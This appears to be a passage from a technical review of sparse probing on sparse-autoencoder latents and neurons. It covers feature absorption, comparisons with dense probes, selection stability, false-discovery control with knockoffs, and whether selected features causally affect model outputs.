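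The default test is also noisiest at $k=1$. Two SAEs must differ by 3.5 points for a single run of each to reliably tell them apart, compared with 1.2 points at $k=5$. This is likely because several latents often have similar mean differences, so a new random sample can change which one ranks first. That change matters less when five latents are selected.

### Splitting and absorption

A concept can fail to get its own latent in two well-known ways. One is *feature splitting*, where a larger dictionary replaces one latent with several narrower ones. For example, a small dictionary might have one latent for words that start with L, while a larger one has separate latents for capital and lowercase L. A probe for the letter then needs both latents, just as a probe for athletes needed a neuron for each sport.

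*Feature absorption* is harder to spot. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and co-workers described it in 2024 after studying which latents detect a word's first letter. A latent may seem to fire on every word starting with S, but not fire on a few of them for no visible reason. A more specific latent fires on those words instead. Karvonen and colleagues attribute this to the pressure for sparsity, which has this effect whenever one concept implies another.

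For example, let $s$ and $h$ be perpendicular unit vectors, where $s$ is the direction for "starts with S" and $h$ is the direction for everything else about the word "short". The activation vector is $s$ on a typical S word and $s+h$ on "short". An SAE could represent "short" with one latent for $s$ and another for $h$, each with activation 1, giving an L1 penalty of 2. If the second latent instead pointed along $(s+h)/\sqrt2$, it could reconstruct "short" by itself with activation $\sqrt2$. The reconstruction would be just as exact, but the penalty would fall to about 1.41 and only one latent would be active.

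For this to work, the S latent has to stay off when the word is "short". Giving its encoder the weights $s-h$ can achieve this, since they give 1 on other S words and $1-1=0$ on "short". The reconstruction loses nothing, because "short" always starts with S. But a probe that uses only the S latent now misses "short", while a dense probe on the original activations still detects it, because the weights $s$ give 1 on "short" as well as on other S words.

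Absorption produces type B features, which fire on only some of the positive examples and never on negative ones. A ranking can easily put them in the wrong order when the dictionary also contains near copies, as trained dictionaries sometimes do. Suppose half the words in a data set start with S, and four latents fire only on S words, with the same activation whenever they are on.

| Latent | Share of S words it fires on | Accuracy alone |
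|---|---|---|
| Main S latent | 80% | 90% |
| Near copy, which fires only when the main latent does | 70% | 85% |
| "short" | 12% | 56% |
| "said" | 8% | 54% |

Together, the last two latents fire on the words where the main one does not. Ranking by mean difference picks the main latent and its near copy, which together still give 90 per cent, while the main latent and "short" give 96 per cent. With three latents, the ranking reaches 96 per cent and the best set reaches 100. Forward selection finds the best set at every size here, because each added latent helps once the main one is in the set. It takes only minutes, even with a large dictionary.

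Real cases may be less favourable to joint selection. Karvonen and colleagues illustrate absorption with a latent that fires on 95 per cent of words beginning with S. If the remaining 5 per cent were spread evenly over 50 words, each with its own latent, each of these latents would fire on one S word in a thousand. A data set with a thousand positive examples would then contain about one firing of each, which is too little for any method that learns from labels.

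The latents' directions can help here. SAEBench, as described in *Feature Hedging* (2025), measures absorption by finding a letter's main latents with k-sparse probing, then looking for other latents that align with a dense probe's direction and fire in their place. In the calculation above, the absorbing latent has a cosine of 0.71 with $s$, so a dense probe that had learned $s$ from other words would reveal the latent even if "short" never appeared among the labelled examples. The same check could screen latents for joint selection, though it requires training a dense probe first.

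If sparsity causes absorption, less sparse SAEs should make better single-latent probes, and to some extent they do. Karvonen and colleagues found less absorption when more latents were active per token. The best scores at $k=1$ came from plain ReLU SAEs with more than 200 latents active, which is more than researchers usually consider interpretable. Larger dictionaries made absorption worse in every design, though only slightly in the Matryoshka SAE, which learns broad and narrow latents together. A larger dictionary is therefore not necessarily closer to having one latent per concept.

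### How many latents a concept needs

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) provides the most extensive evidence. They collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, deliberately including hard ones, such as whether a headline appeared on a newspaper's front page. Using an SAE with 131,000 latents on layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, they increased $k$ from 1 to 512. AUC rose with $k$ on almost every task. Most curves rose fairly smoothly, but a few had a sharp jump at some value of $k$, as one would expect if a few particular latents represented the concept.

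For each task, Kantamneni and colleagues took the top 128 latents by mean difference and fitted a 1-sparse probe to each, since the latent with the largest mean difference is not always the best classifier. Some concepts had an excellent latent. One latent detected the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.999, and another detected places in Italy with an AUC of 0.989. For other concepts, the best latent was only moderately good. The best one for whether a person is an actor reached 0.83.

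A smooth curve could mean that the concept is a union of narrower ones, that its latent has lost cases to absorption, or that the dictionary has no latent for it, so the probe combines loosely related latents instead. These explanations are hard to tell apart in real models because nobody knows the true list of concepts.

Synthetic data avoid this problem. Chanin trained 35 SAEs, each with 4,096 latents, on artificial activations built from 16,384 known directions. Some probing tasks involved detecting one of the known concepts, and others a logical combination of two or three, such as "both A and B". Chanin then checked whether SAEs whose directions matched the true ones more closely also scored higher on sparse probing. The table gives the rank correlations for concepts common enough that the SAEs should have learned them.

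| Task | $k=1$ | $k=4$ | $k=16$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One concept | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Combination of concepts | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.87 |

A 1-sparse probe can't represent a combination of concepts that have separate latents, so even a good SAE gets a poor score. With 16 latents, the probe can represent the combination, and the score closely follows the SAE's quality. For single concepts, 16 latents are too many, because almost every SAE then exceeds 99 per cent accuracy, including some that match the true directions rather poorly.

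The best value of $k$ therefore depends on how the concept breaks down into latents, which researchers usually don't know in advance. Results at one value may not hold at another. Among four very similar SAEs trained on a real model, Chanin found a correlation of −0.4 between their rankings at $k=1$ and $k=10$, although four SAEs are too few for the exact figure to be reliable.

### Sparse probes on latents against dense probes

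An SAE doesn't reconstruct activations perfectly, so its latents hold less information than the activations. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore expected dense probes to do better when labelled data were plentiful. They hoped latents would help under harder conditions, where a dense probe with thousands of weights might fit noise. They tested four such conditions: few training examples, very unequal classes, wrong labels, and test text of a different kind from the training text.

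They ranked the latents by mean difference, kept the top 16 or 128, and fitted a logistic regression with an L1 penalty. The penalty could remove latents but not add any that the ranking had left out. Gurnee and colleagues' L1 probes had chosen up to eight neurons from 1,024. Here the ranking kept exactly $k$ latents, so the selection was entirely single-feature, and the results can't show what an L1 search over the whole dictionary would find.

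To measure the practical value of SAE probes, the researchers imagined an analyst who, for each task, picks the method with the highest AUC on validation data and records its AUC on test data. The baseline methods were logistic regression on the activations, logistic regression after reducing the number of dimensions, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network. The researchers then added SAE probes to the analyst's options, repeated the procedure and measured the change in test AUC.

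With ample data, SAE probes did worse than the baselines, as the researchers had expected. With few examples or unequal classes, adding SAE probes to the collection of methods didn't improve average performance, although the selection procedure chose them on as many as 40 tasks. With very few examples, several methods often tied with perfect validation scores, and the researchers broke these ties in favour of the SAE probe. For wrong labels, they compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression, because corrupted validation data isn't a reliable basis for choosing a method, and the latents again didn't help. They found the same pattern on Llama-3.1-8B.

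The researchers used layer 20 throughout because dense probes did best there, which favoured the baselines. If a layer has no clean latent for a concept, a dense probe can still combine many weakly related directions, but a sparse probe can't. Letting each method use its own best layer would have been fairer, although it probably wouldn't have reversed the average result.

Earlier work at Anthropic reported a slight advantage for probes on latents over probes on raw activations. Kantamneni and colleagues point out that this work used a single data set and a weak baseline. The latent probes used each latent's highest value anywhere in the text, and the baseline used the highest value of each raw activation coordinate. Taking the maximum makes sense for latents, but raw coordinates have no special meaning, so their maxima mix unrelated information.

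They tested this explanation on 60 of their tasks. When the SAE probes used only the last token, they beat the baselines 2.2 per cent of the time. Using each latent's maximum over the text raised this to 19.6 per cent. The researchers then let the baselines use the whole text too, with a probe that learns how much weight to give each token, and the SAE probes' share of wins fell to 8.7 per cent.

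Latents were more convenient for inspecting data. In a standard data set for grammatical correctness, one latent seemed to fire on ungrammatical sentences, including many labelled as correct. Kantamneni and colleagues had three language models judge 1,000 sentences, and the majority judgement differed from the label for 25 per cent of them. On those sentences, the single latent agreed with the majority most often, followed by a probe on 128 latents and then the dense baseline.

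A 1-sparse probe can learn almost no labelling errors, which may be why it did well on the mislabelled sentences. But the three classifiers were about equally accurate over all 1,000 sentences, so the 1-sparse probe must have done worse on the correctly labelled ones. The researchers also found mislabelled sentences by looking at where dense logistic regression disagreed most confidently with the labels.

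### When the texts change

Kantamneni and colleagues tested how well SAE probes transfer to new kinds of text. On eight tasks, they translated the texts, altered the names in them or replaced historical figures with cartoon characters. The SAE probes often transferred worse than logistic regression on the activations, even though a probe on a few meaningful latents might be expected to have fewer accidental patterns to rely on.

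They considered that the selected latents might reflect accidental patterns in the training data, or might be relevant but respond too narrowly. To check, they took the top eight latents by mean difference on three of the tasks and had one language model describe each latent from the texts that activate it. Another model ranked the descriptions by relevance. If accidental patterns were the problem, keeping only the most relevant latent should help.

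Going from eight latents to one raised the AUC on the changed texts by 0.024 on one task and 0.052 on another. On the third task, whether a historical figure was a politician, the paper reports an increase of 0.077. This must be a mistake for "decrease", because the paper later concludes that the task needs all eight latents, and an appendix caption lists it as the one that didn't improve. The first two gains were small compared with the AUC the probes had lost when the texts changed.

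The more important problem appeared with the "living room" latent, whose AUC fell from 0.999 on English texts to 0.64 on French translations. When the researchers translated the phrase into 15 languages, the latent was most active on the English version and didn't fire on the French one. Its description, "mentions of living rooms", was accurate for English but didn't mention that the latent's activity depended on the language.

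A better selection method could not have detected from English examples that the latent would fail in French. Choosing more varied latents might have helped if one of them responded to the phrase in several languages, but a joint method would have had no basis for choosing that one. It would have added almost nothing on the English training set, where the first latent was already nearly perfect.

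### Detecting harmful intent

Lewis Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a similar failure in 2025 on a more practically important task, detecting harmful intent in texts unlike the probes' training data. Dense linear probes worked, but sparse probes on SAE latents did much worse. This and several other disappointing results led the team to give SAE research a lower priority.

Marks, who co-wrote *The Geometry of Truth*, objected that such experiments test whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few concepts, rather than testing SAEs themselves. Even if an SAE split activations perfectly into understandable latents with nothing missing, he would not necessarily expect sparse probes on those latents to transfer better than dense ones. He thinks a fairer test would have a person use their understanding of the latents to decide which ones the probe may use.

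Neel Nanda, one of the post's authors, replied that slightly worse performance would not have worried him, but the gap was large. He thinks this suggests that the SAE failed to find the right concept, either because the model doesn't represent harmful intent as a single concept or because the SAE is poor. Another commenter proposed an intermediate explanation, that the SAE may have found the model's own concept of harmful intent, which overlaps heavily with the benchmark's definition but isn't identical to it. A probe on that one latent can't adjust to the benchmark's definition as a dense probe can.

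The pruning experiment is close to the test that Marks prefers, except that it used a language model instead of a person. Its gains were modest, but it covered only three tasks and relied on descriptions that can be wrong or incomplete.

Synthetic data help to separate the two positions, because the concept is built to be one of the directions that an ideal SAE would find. In *SynthSAEBench* (2026), dense logistic probes on the activations reached a mean F1 of 0.974, while the best SAE design peaked at about 0.88. A perfect SAE would have scored 1. So Marks may be right that a perfect SAE need not help detect harmful intent, but current SAEs also lose information about concepts that a perfect SAE would capture.

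In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) identify the SAE's encoder as one place where the loss occurs. The encoder estimates all the latents with one matrix multiplication and a simple nonlinearity, and its estimates can be poor even when the latents point in the right directions. On synthetic activations built from 3,072 known directions, a ReLU SAE recovered the directions almost perfectly, with an average cosine of 0.98, but its latents had an average correlation of only 0.83 with the true activations.

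When the researchers kept those directions and solved for the best sparse activations on each input separately, the correlation rose to 0.975. A probe on these improved activations would have cleaner inputs, even if it selected latents the same way. With about 12,000 true directions, the SAE no longer found them, and solving for each input separately only raised the correlation from 0.16 to 0.17.

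### Random directions and single-token cues

A good sparse probe doesn't prove that training the SAE helped. According to Chanin, a 2026 study by Anton Korznikov and co-workers found that baselines with random features matched trained SAEs on sparse probing, automated descriptions of latents and editing model behaviour. With tens of thousands of candidates, a ranking can find one that separates the classes even if it was never trained to represent a concept. SAEBench compares latents only with raw coordinates, which leaves this possibility open. A random dictionary of the same size would be a better control.

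The synthetic experiments are somewhat more encouraging, since sparse probing tended to give higher scores to SAEs that had found the true directions. On single concepts too rare for the SAEs to have learned, the scores' correlation with SAE quality was close to zero at $k=1$, as it should be. However, the synthetic activations were sums of fixed directions. SAEs are built on the assumption that activations have this structure, and real activations may not.

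Latents should also suit some concepts better than others. An SAE reconstructs one token's activations at a time, and its training penalises every active latent. A latent that fires strongly on one word or punctuation mark easily reduces the reconstruction error by more than the penalty it adds. A quality that shifts many tokens slightly, such as a writer's style or intent, would require some latent to be active on nearly every token while reducing the error only a little on each. Sparse codes should therefore capture cues found in single tokens better than behaviour spread across a whole text.

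Several of the results fit this argument. Taking each latent's maximum over a text helped SAE probes, as we would expect if latents mark local cues. For classifying texts as written by a person or by ChatGPT, Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent with an AUC of 0.82 that fired mainly on full stops and other punctuation. In that data set, the AI texts were more likely to end with a full stop and the human texts with a space.

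Marks mentions a similar case from his own work, in which researchers used latents to remove gender bias from a profession classifier. Deleting gendered words from the texts also worked well.

When Kantamneni and colleagues ran the dense probe for the same task over 2.8 million tokens of other text, it too was most active on punctuation. The punctuation example is therefore not evidence that sparse codes are uniquely prone to such shortcuts. A joint method would also have used the full stop, because it predicted the label in the task's data set.

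## How far can a selected set be trusted?

A selection method always returns a set, even if another set would predict just as well or none of the features is related to the concept. Someone who reports that five latents detect French should therefore know whether the method would select the same five on new texts, and whether those latents would still predict French there.

### Equally good sets

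Let $x_6$ be the neuron $x_3$ plus a little independent noise, with variance 0.01, so that the two have a within-class correlation of 0.995. With unlimited data, $x_3$ ranks slightly higher, with a standardised mean difference of 1 against 0.995. In a sample of 200 texts, half of them French, chance shifts the gap between the two scores by about 0.016, three times its true size, so $x_6$ ranks higher in 38 per cent of samples. Even with 5,000 texts, it ranks higher in about 6 per cent. The order is unstable because the two neurons are almost equally good, differing in accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points.

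If two neurons carry nearly the same signal, a single-feature ranking that selects two features would keep both unless something else scored higher. An L1 probe adds the higher-scoring neuron first. The other then hardly correlates with the probe's errors, so it stays out. Faletto and Bien (2022), in *Cluster Stability Selection*, prove this for the lasso in a simple case. Two features each equal a hidden signal plus a little noise, and a third carries a separate, slightly weaker signal. As the sample grows and the noise shrinks, the lasso almost always picks one of the near copies first, each about half the time, and the third feature second.

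A set of features that stays the same across samples can be less useful than one that changes. For example, a single-feature ranking could put the same ten near copies of one neuron in its top ten places on every sample, while an L1 probe could select a different but more useful set each time.

Equally good sets also occur when no feature is a near copy of another. *Panning for Gold* (Candès, Fan and colleagues, 2016) gives an example with two independent features $X_1$ and $X_2$, a third feature $X_3=X_1-X_2$, and an outcome that depends only on $X_1+X_2$. Any two of the features determine the third, so all three pairs predict equally well, although no two features have an absolute correlation above 0.71.

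### Duplicated latents

SAE dictionaries contain many latents that look like duplicates. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) examined more than 600 SAEs and called two latents redundant if their decoder directions (the columns of $D$) had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. They ranked latents by dominance, the average share of the total activation that a latent contributes. In the median SAE, the most dominant quarter of latents had 1.64 times as many redundant partners per latent as active latents overall. In standard ReLU SAEs, 26 per cent of the ten most dominant latents had a redundant partner within that quarter. Ranking by raw mean difference favours latents with large activations, so it probably often selects dominant latents.

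However, two latents with the same direction may not be copies for a probe, because a probe uses only their activations. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, prove that two latents can share a decoder direction and never fire together, or have perpendicular directions and always fire together. Zhang and Wang found a real pair close to the first case in an SAE for Pythia-160M. One latent fires on "the" and the other on possessives such as "whose". Their directions have a cosine of 0.74, but they fired 316 and 57 times and only seven of those firings coincided. Across the SAEs that Zhang and Wang analysed, 21.5 per cent of pairs with similar directions fired in mostly different places.

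A probe for a concept that covers both contexts would need both latents, just as it would need both type B neurons. Discarding one latent as a duplicate would lose the examples that only it detects. To find features that are redundant for a probe, one should compare their activations instead of their directions.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that SAEs trained on the same data with different random seeds can recover substantially different features. A set of latents that is stable across samples of text may therefore have no exact counterpart in an SAE trained with another seed.

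### Stability selection and repeated removal

*Stability selection*, which Meinshausen and Bühlmann introduced in a 2008 paper of that name, measures how much a selected set depends on the sample:

1. Draw a random half of the examples and run the selection method on it.
2. Repeat this many times, for example 100.
3. For each feature, compute the share of runs that selected it.
4. Keep the features whose share reaches a threshold, such as 75 per cent.

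Repeating the selection on random half-sized samples, and keeping only the features selected in at least 75 per cent of them, removes most features that the method selects only by luck. Faletto and Bien state a bound for features that the method would select from at most 5 per cent of such samples. On average, the 75 per cent threshold keeps at most a tenth as many of these features as a single run would select.

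Near copies of a feature cause a problem known as vote splitting. If ten neurons are almost the same, an L1 probe may select each in a tenth of the runs, so all ten miss the threshold. Faletto and Bien simulated 200 examples with ten near copies of a strong signal, ten weaker independent features and 80 noise features. Many of the weak features were selected more often than the near copies, although any one of the copies would have predicted better.

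Their remedy is to group correlated features first, count a run as a vote for a group if it selects any member, and then average the members into a single feature. This works only if the groups are right, and *Quantifying uncertainty and stability among highly correlated predictors* (2025) warns that they may be wrong or that the relationships may be more complex than simple correlations. For example, the three features in the example by Candès and colleagues don't divide into groups of near copies. The 2025 paper instead compares the subspaces that the selected features span, so selecting a good substitute for a feature also counts as support for that feature.

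Another way to look for substitutes is to select a set, record its accuracy on held-out examples, remove its features and select again. If accuracy barely falls, the first set was one of several about equally good ones. For single features, this would find $x_3$, $x_6$ and $x_4$ in turn, each with about 69 per cent accuracy. For pairs chosen from the original four features by exhaustive search, the first round gives $x_1$ and $x_2$, with 98 per cent accuracy, and the second gives $x_3$ and $x_4$, with 76 per cent. The large drop shows that the remaining features can't replace the first pair. Repeated removal also finds near copies that stability selection would miss because each is selected in only some of the resampled runs.

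### Choosing features on the test data

Using test examples to choose features inflates the test result. This error is called selection bias, and it can be very large when there are many features.

Suppose a dictionary has 131,072 latents, all independent Gaussian noise, and an analyst has 100 texts, half of them French. Using all 100 texts, the analyst picks the ten latents whose means differ most between the French texts and the others. By chance alone, these differences will average about 0.83 standard deviations. The analyst then uses half of the texts to learn the sign of each latent's weight, adds up the ten signed activations and tests the result on the other half. The accuracy will be about 90 per cent, but it would be 50 per cent on new texts.

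The fitting step used only training texts, but the selection step had already used the test labels. Every step that uses labels has to stay inside the training split, including screening features by mean difference and choosing the layer, penalty and $k$. Repeating the selection on each cross-validation split also gives a rough idea of how stable it is.

### Random labels and random networks

A *control task* is a task on which a sound method should do badly if the result of interest is real. The simplest way to make one is to shuffle the labels among the examples and repeat the whole procedure, including selection. If the classes are equally common, accuracy on held-out examples should then be close to 50 per cent. In the example with 100 texts, it would again be about 90 per cent, which would reveal the error. Shuffling the labels after selecting the features would not test the selection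 step.

Antverg and Belinkov assign random labels to words to test for memorisation instead, and a probe can do well on these labels without any leak from the test set.

Neither control shows that the network learned the concept. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a study in which an uncorrected analysis of a brain scan found responses to human emotions in a dead fish. The paper passes 300 film-review sentences through a BERT model with random weights. Several principal components of the activations correlate with sentiment at the 5 per cent significance level, and a simple probe predicts sentiment better than chance in cross-validation.

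Correcting for the number of tests would remove the weak correlations. The probe's result may be real, because even random layers pass on information about which words a sentence contains. To show that training made a concept easier to read, one should run the same selection and probe on the network with random weights and compare the results.

### Two null hypotheses

To decide which features are more than lucky, one has to define what a feature would look like if it had nothing to contribute. There are two common definitions:

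- Under the *unconditional null hypothesis*, the feature is independent of the label.
- Under the *conditional null hypothesis*, the feature is independent of the label once all the other features are known.

They disagree about suppressors and redundant features. Take the four original features together with $x_5$, which is $x_3$ plus noise of variance 1.

| Feature | Independent of the label? | Independent once the others are known? |
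|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ (polysemantic neuron) | No | No |
| $x_2$ (suppressor) | Yes | No |
| $x_3$ and $x_4$ (separate signals) | No | No |
| $x_5$ (noisy copy of $x_3$) | No | Yes |

Testing each feature separately tests the unconditional null hypothesis that the feature is unrelated to the label, ignoring the other features. At the usual 5 per cent level, 131,072 latents that are all unrelated to the label would give about 6,550 false positives. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead limits the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of false positives among the selected features. With $d$ features and a target rate of $q$, it finds the largest $i$ for which the $i$-th smallest p-value is at most $qi/d$, and selects the features with the $i$ smallest p-values.

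*SeqMaestro* (2026), a system for finding patterns in DNA and RNA sequences, tests each feature's AUC this way on held-out data. It gets the p-values by shuffling, so the number of shuffles limits how small they can be. For a single latent out of 131,072 to pass at a 10 per cent target, its p-value must be below 0.00000077, which takes about 1.3 million shuffles.

The procedure's guarantee requires the tests to be independent or to have a form of positive dependence. According to Candès and colleagues, the false discovery rate usually stays below the target under other kinds of dependence too, but the actual share of false positives can vary widely from one data set to another. Single-feature tests also can't find the suppressor $x_2$, because it satisfies their null hypothesis.

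The conditional null is closer to the aim of joint selection. In a logistic model, a feature satisfies it exactly when its true weight is zero, provided that no feature is fully determined by the others. Without that condition, useful features can satisfy it too. Two exact copies of a useful neuron both do, since each adds nothing once the other is known, and so do all three features in the example with $X_3=X_1-X_2$. Selecting features by testing the conditional null can then leave out every member of a group that is useful as a whole.

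### The knockoff procedure

The knockoff method of Candès and colleagues tests the conditional null for all features at once. It compares each feature with an artificial *knockoff* that has the same relationships to the other features but adds no information about the label beyond that in the real features.

1. Generate a knockoff $\tilde{x}_j$ of every feature without looking at the labels. Exchanging any features with their knockoffs must leave the joint distribution of the whole collection unchanged.
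2. Fit one model, such as an L1 logistic regression, to the features and knockoffs together.
3. For each feature, compute $W_j=|w_j|-|\tilde{w}_j|$, the size of its weight minus the size of its knockoff's weight.
4. Find the smallest threshold $t>0$ for which
$$\frac{1+\#\{j: W_j\le -t\}}{\#\{j: W_j\ge t\}}\le q$$
5. Select the features with $W_j\ge t$.

If a feature satisfies the conditional null, the labels give no way to distinguish it from its knockoff, so $W_j$ is equally likely to be positive or negative. The number of features with $W_j$ below $-t$ therefore estimates how many null features have $W_j$ above $t$. Using this estimate to choose $t$ keeps the false discovery rate at or below $q$.

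A knockoff of $x_5$ must be as correlated with $x_3$ as $x_5$ itself is. A shuffled copy would not work because shuffling destroys that correlation, and the real $x_5$ could then look useful merely because it resembles $x_3$.

For centred Gaussian features with covariance matrix $C$, one can draw the knockoffs from a Gaussian with

$$\text{mean } x-SC^{-1}x,\qquad \text{covariance } 2S-SC^{-1}S$$

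where $S$ is a diagonal matrix that sets how much each knockoff differs from its original. The difference can't be large when features are nearly copies. With $x_3$ and $x_6$ scaled to unit variance and equal entries in $S$, each knockoff has a correlation of at least 0.99 with its original. The method then rarely detects either neuron, though it still limits false discoveries.

The "1+" in the numerator also sets a minimum size for the selected set. At a 10 per cent target, the method must select at least ten features or none. Selecting five would require a target of at least 20 per cent, so knockoffs are poorly suited to the small sets often used in sparse probing.

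### Knockoffs on neurons

Vu, Nguyen and Thai (2022), in *NeuCEPT*, applied knockoffs to neurons in image classifiers. They used the activation of a class's output neuron instead of a label, to find neurons related to the model's own prediction. They set the target precision (one minus the false discovery rate) at 90 to 98 per cent for LeNet, a small network they trained to distinguish even from odd digits, and at 40 to 80 per cent for the larger VGG network. At the lowest target, more than half of the selected neurons could be false discoveries.

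Knockoffs are drawn at random, so a second draw can lead to a different set. Vu and colleagues therefore ran the method 50 times for more stable results. To test the selected neurons, they added noise to the network while protecting those neurons from it. In most tests, the network stayed more accurate than when they protected neurons chosen by four standard attribution methods.

The distribution of real activations is unknown, so the researchers had to estimate it. They cite tests by Candès and colleagues in which the false discovery rate rarely exceeded its target, even with a loosely estimated covariance. This is reassuring for roughly Gaussian features, but it doesn't show whether the rate would stay within its target for features with a very different distribution.

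### Knockoffs on SAE latents

Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applied the method to an SAE with 32,768 latents on layer 3 of Pythia-70M. The task was to classify 4,096 sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. He kept the 512 latents with the highest average activation, generated Gaussian knockoffs and selected 129 latents at a target false discovery rate of 10 per cent. He concludes that about a quarter of the 512 carry information about the task and the rest are noise or spurious correlations.

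The guarantee requires that swapping a latent with its knockoff leave the joint distribution of the features unchanged, and Gaussian knockoffs don't meet this requirement here. One of the ten highest-ranked latents is zero on 95 per cent of inputs, while a Gaussian knockoff is almost never exactly zero and is often negative. The false discovery rate might still be close to 10 per cent, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. Shuffling the labels would provide a partial check, because the method should then select nothing in at least 90 per cent of runs. Enkhbayar reports no such test.

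The activity filter ignores the labels, so it doesn't cause selection bias. But it discards 98 per cent of the dictionary, including any rare latent that responds to a particular kind of praise. Vu and colleagues found a neuron in Inception-v3 that helps distinguish single goldfish from shoals but is not among the most active for goldfish, so a filter like this could miss it. The filter also changes the hypothesis, because a latent that adds information beyond the other 511 might add nothing if all 32,768 were available.

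The unselected latents are not necessarily noise. Some may be redundant, and others may carry a signal too weak to pass the threshold. Of the 512 statistics, 332 were positive and 180 were not. If the knockoffs were valid, null latents would produce about as many positive values as negative ones, so at least about 150 latents would have to be informative.

Enkhbayar reports 77.4 per cent accuracy, but only on the training sentences. According to a figure caption, the classifier used the selected latents, but according to the main text, it used all 512 latents and their knockoffs. This matters because a classifier with more inputs can fit more noise. If the classes were equally common, an unpenalised linear fit to pure noise would reach a training accuracy of about 57 per cent with 129 inputs and 72 per cent with 1,024. The L1 penalty would lower both figures, but only a test on new sentences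 could show how well the latents predict.

He also reports that the selected latents' statistics average 5.4 times the mean absolute value of the others, and treats this as evidence of a real signal. But he used the same statistics to select the latents, so some separation is inevitable. If all the statistics were normally distributed noise, selecting the top quarter would still give a ratio of 2.

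Null latents produce negative statistics by design, whenever the random knockoff happens to get the larger weight. Strongly negative values therefore don't show that those latents encode misleading patterns, as he suggests they do. The method uses the negative values to estimate how many of its selections are false. When it selects 129 latents at a 10 per cent target, at most 11 latents can lie as far below zero as the selected ones lie above it, and from that count the method estimates that about a dozen of the 129 may be false. All the results come from one random seed, and another draw of the knockoffs would probably give different latents the most negative values.

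## Does the model use the features a probe selects?

A set of features can predict a concept reliably on new texts even if changing those features would not change the model's output. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) points out that activations alone can't establish that a latent contributes to the output. To establish that, one has to change the latent and measure the effect on the output.

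Researchers mostly use three techniques to test whether a model uses the features a probe selects. *Ablation* removes a feature by setting its activation to zero or to its average. *Steering* adds a multiple of a direction to the activations. *Attribution patching* estimates the effect of an edit without making it. It uses the gradient (the slope of the output with respect to each activation), which takes one backward pass through the network to compute.

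*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) gives an example in which the latent most important for prediction has less effect on the model's output than a lower-ranked one. Given the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", the language model Gemma-2-9B assigns "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. Guo, Li and Chen ranked 39 latents by their importance for predicting the probability of the right answer on prompts of this kind. Ablating the top-ranked latent raised the probability only to 0.353, while ablating the 23rd raised it to 0.403. They chose the example using a rule that admitted only cases favourable to their own selection method, so it isn't evidence of how common such reversals are.

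### What observation cannot determine

Suppose two neurons have equal activations on every natural text. A later layer's output might equal the first activation, the second, or five times the first minus four times the second. The output would be the same in all three cases on every natural text, as would any score computed from those texts. But raising the first activation alone by one unit would raise the output by 1, 0 or 5, respectively.

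Guo and colleagues prove a general version of this. Let $F(x)$ be the model's output as a function of the activations $x$, and let $V$ be the space spanned by the differences between observed activation vectors. Take any vector $\zeta$ perpendicular to $V$ and any observed activation vector $x_1$, and define

$$F_\zeta(x)=F(x)+\zeta\cdot(x-x_1)$$

The added term is zero on every observed activation vector, so $F$ and $F_\zeta$ fit the observations equally well. But if an edit changes the activations by $\bar u$ on average, its average effects under $F$ and $F_\zeta$ differ by $\bar u\cdot\zeta$. If $\bar u$ is not in $V$, we can choose $\zeta$ to give the average effect under $F_\zeta$ any value, positive or negative.

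The result applies to every statistic of the observed activations and outputs, including mean differences, AUC and probe weights. It also applies to joint selection, since even an exact search for the best $k$-sparse probe uses only the same observations. The argument assumes a favorable case, in which the probe predicts the model's own output. A concept label such as "this text is French" may be unrelated to that output.

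The limit matters less when the observations cover more of the activation space. In the study's evaluation data, over 99.9 per cent of the length of a typical steering edit lay outside $V$. But each comparison used only prompts with the same answer and the same length, at most eleven at a time, and eleven points span at most ten dimensions. A large and varied collection of texts might span the whole space, and this proof would then not apply. It would still be difficult to estimate the slope of the output along a direction in which the activations hardly vary.

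For a particular network the uncertainty disappears, because anyone with access to its weights can compute the gradient.

### Three reasons for a wrong prediction

Let $H$ be the activations on a random prompt and $\Delta(H)$ the edit. Guo and colleagues define the edit's *attribution* as its average first-order effect,

$$\alpha=\mathbb{E}\big[\Delta(H)\cdot\nabla F(H)\big]$$

A linear probe gives a rival prediction $\rho$, which is its slope times the average change that the edit makes to its input. The researchers show that the gap between the two splits exactly into three terms:

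$$\rho-\alpha = s + c - e$$

Their simplest examples make only one term nonzero at a time.

| Term | Observed activations | Output | Edit | Probe's prediction $\rho$ | First-order effect $\alpha$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stein residual $s$ | −1 or 1 | $x^3$ | add 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Omitted-variable term $c$ | two equal neurons | the second neuron | add 1 to the first | 1 | 0 |
| Edit–gradient covariance $e$ | 0 or 2 | $x^2/4$ | set to 0 | −0.5 | −1 |

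The Stein residual appears when the output is nonlinear. In the first row, a straight line through the two observed points has a slope of 1, but the curve has a slope of 3 at both points. The omitted-variable term appears when the probe's input normally varies with something the edit doesn't change. It also covers edits at tokens the probe doesn't read.

The covariance $e$ is zero for steering because steering makes the same edit on every prompt. Ablation makes a larger edit on prompts where the feature is more active, and the model may be unusually sensitive on those prompts. This matters for latents because they are off on most texts and strongly active on a few.

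The third row also shows that attribution can be wrong. Setting the activation to zero changes nothing on half of the prompts and lowers the output from 1 to 0 on the other half, an average change of −0.5. The probe is right, but the first-order effect is twice the actual change because the curve flattens as the activation approaches zero. Attribution only predicts what an intervention would do, so it has to be checked against real interventions.

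### Testing the predictions

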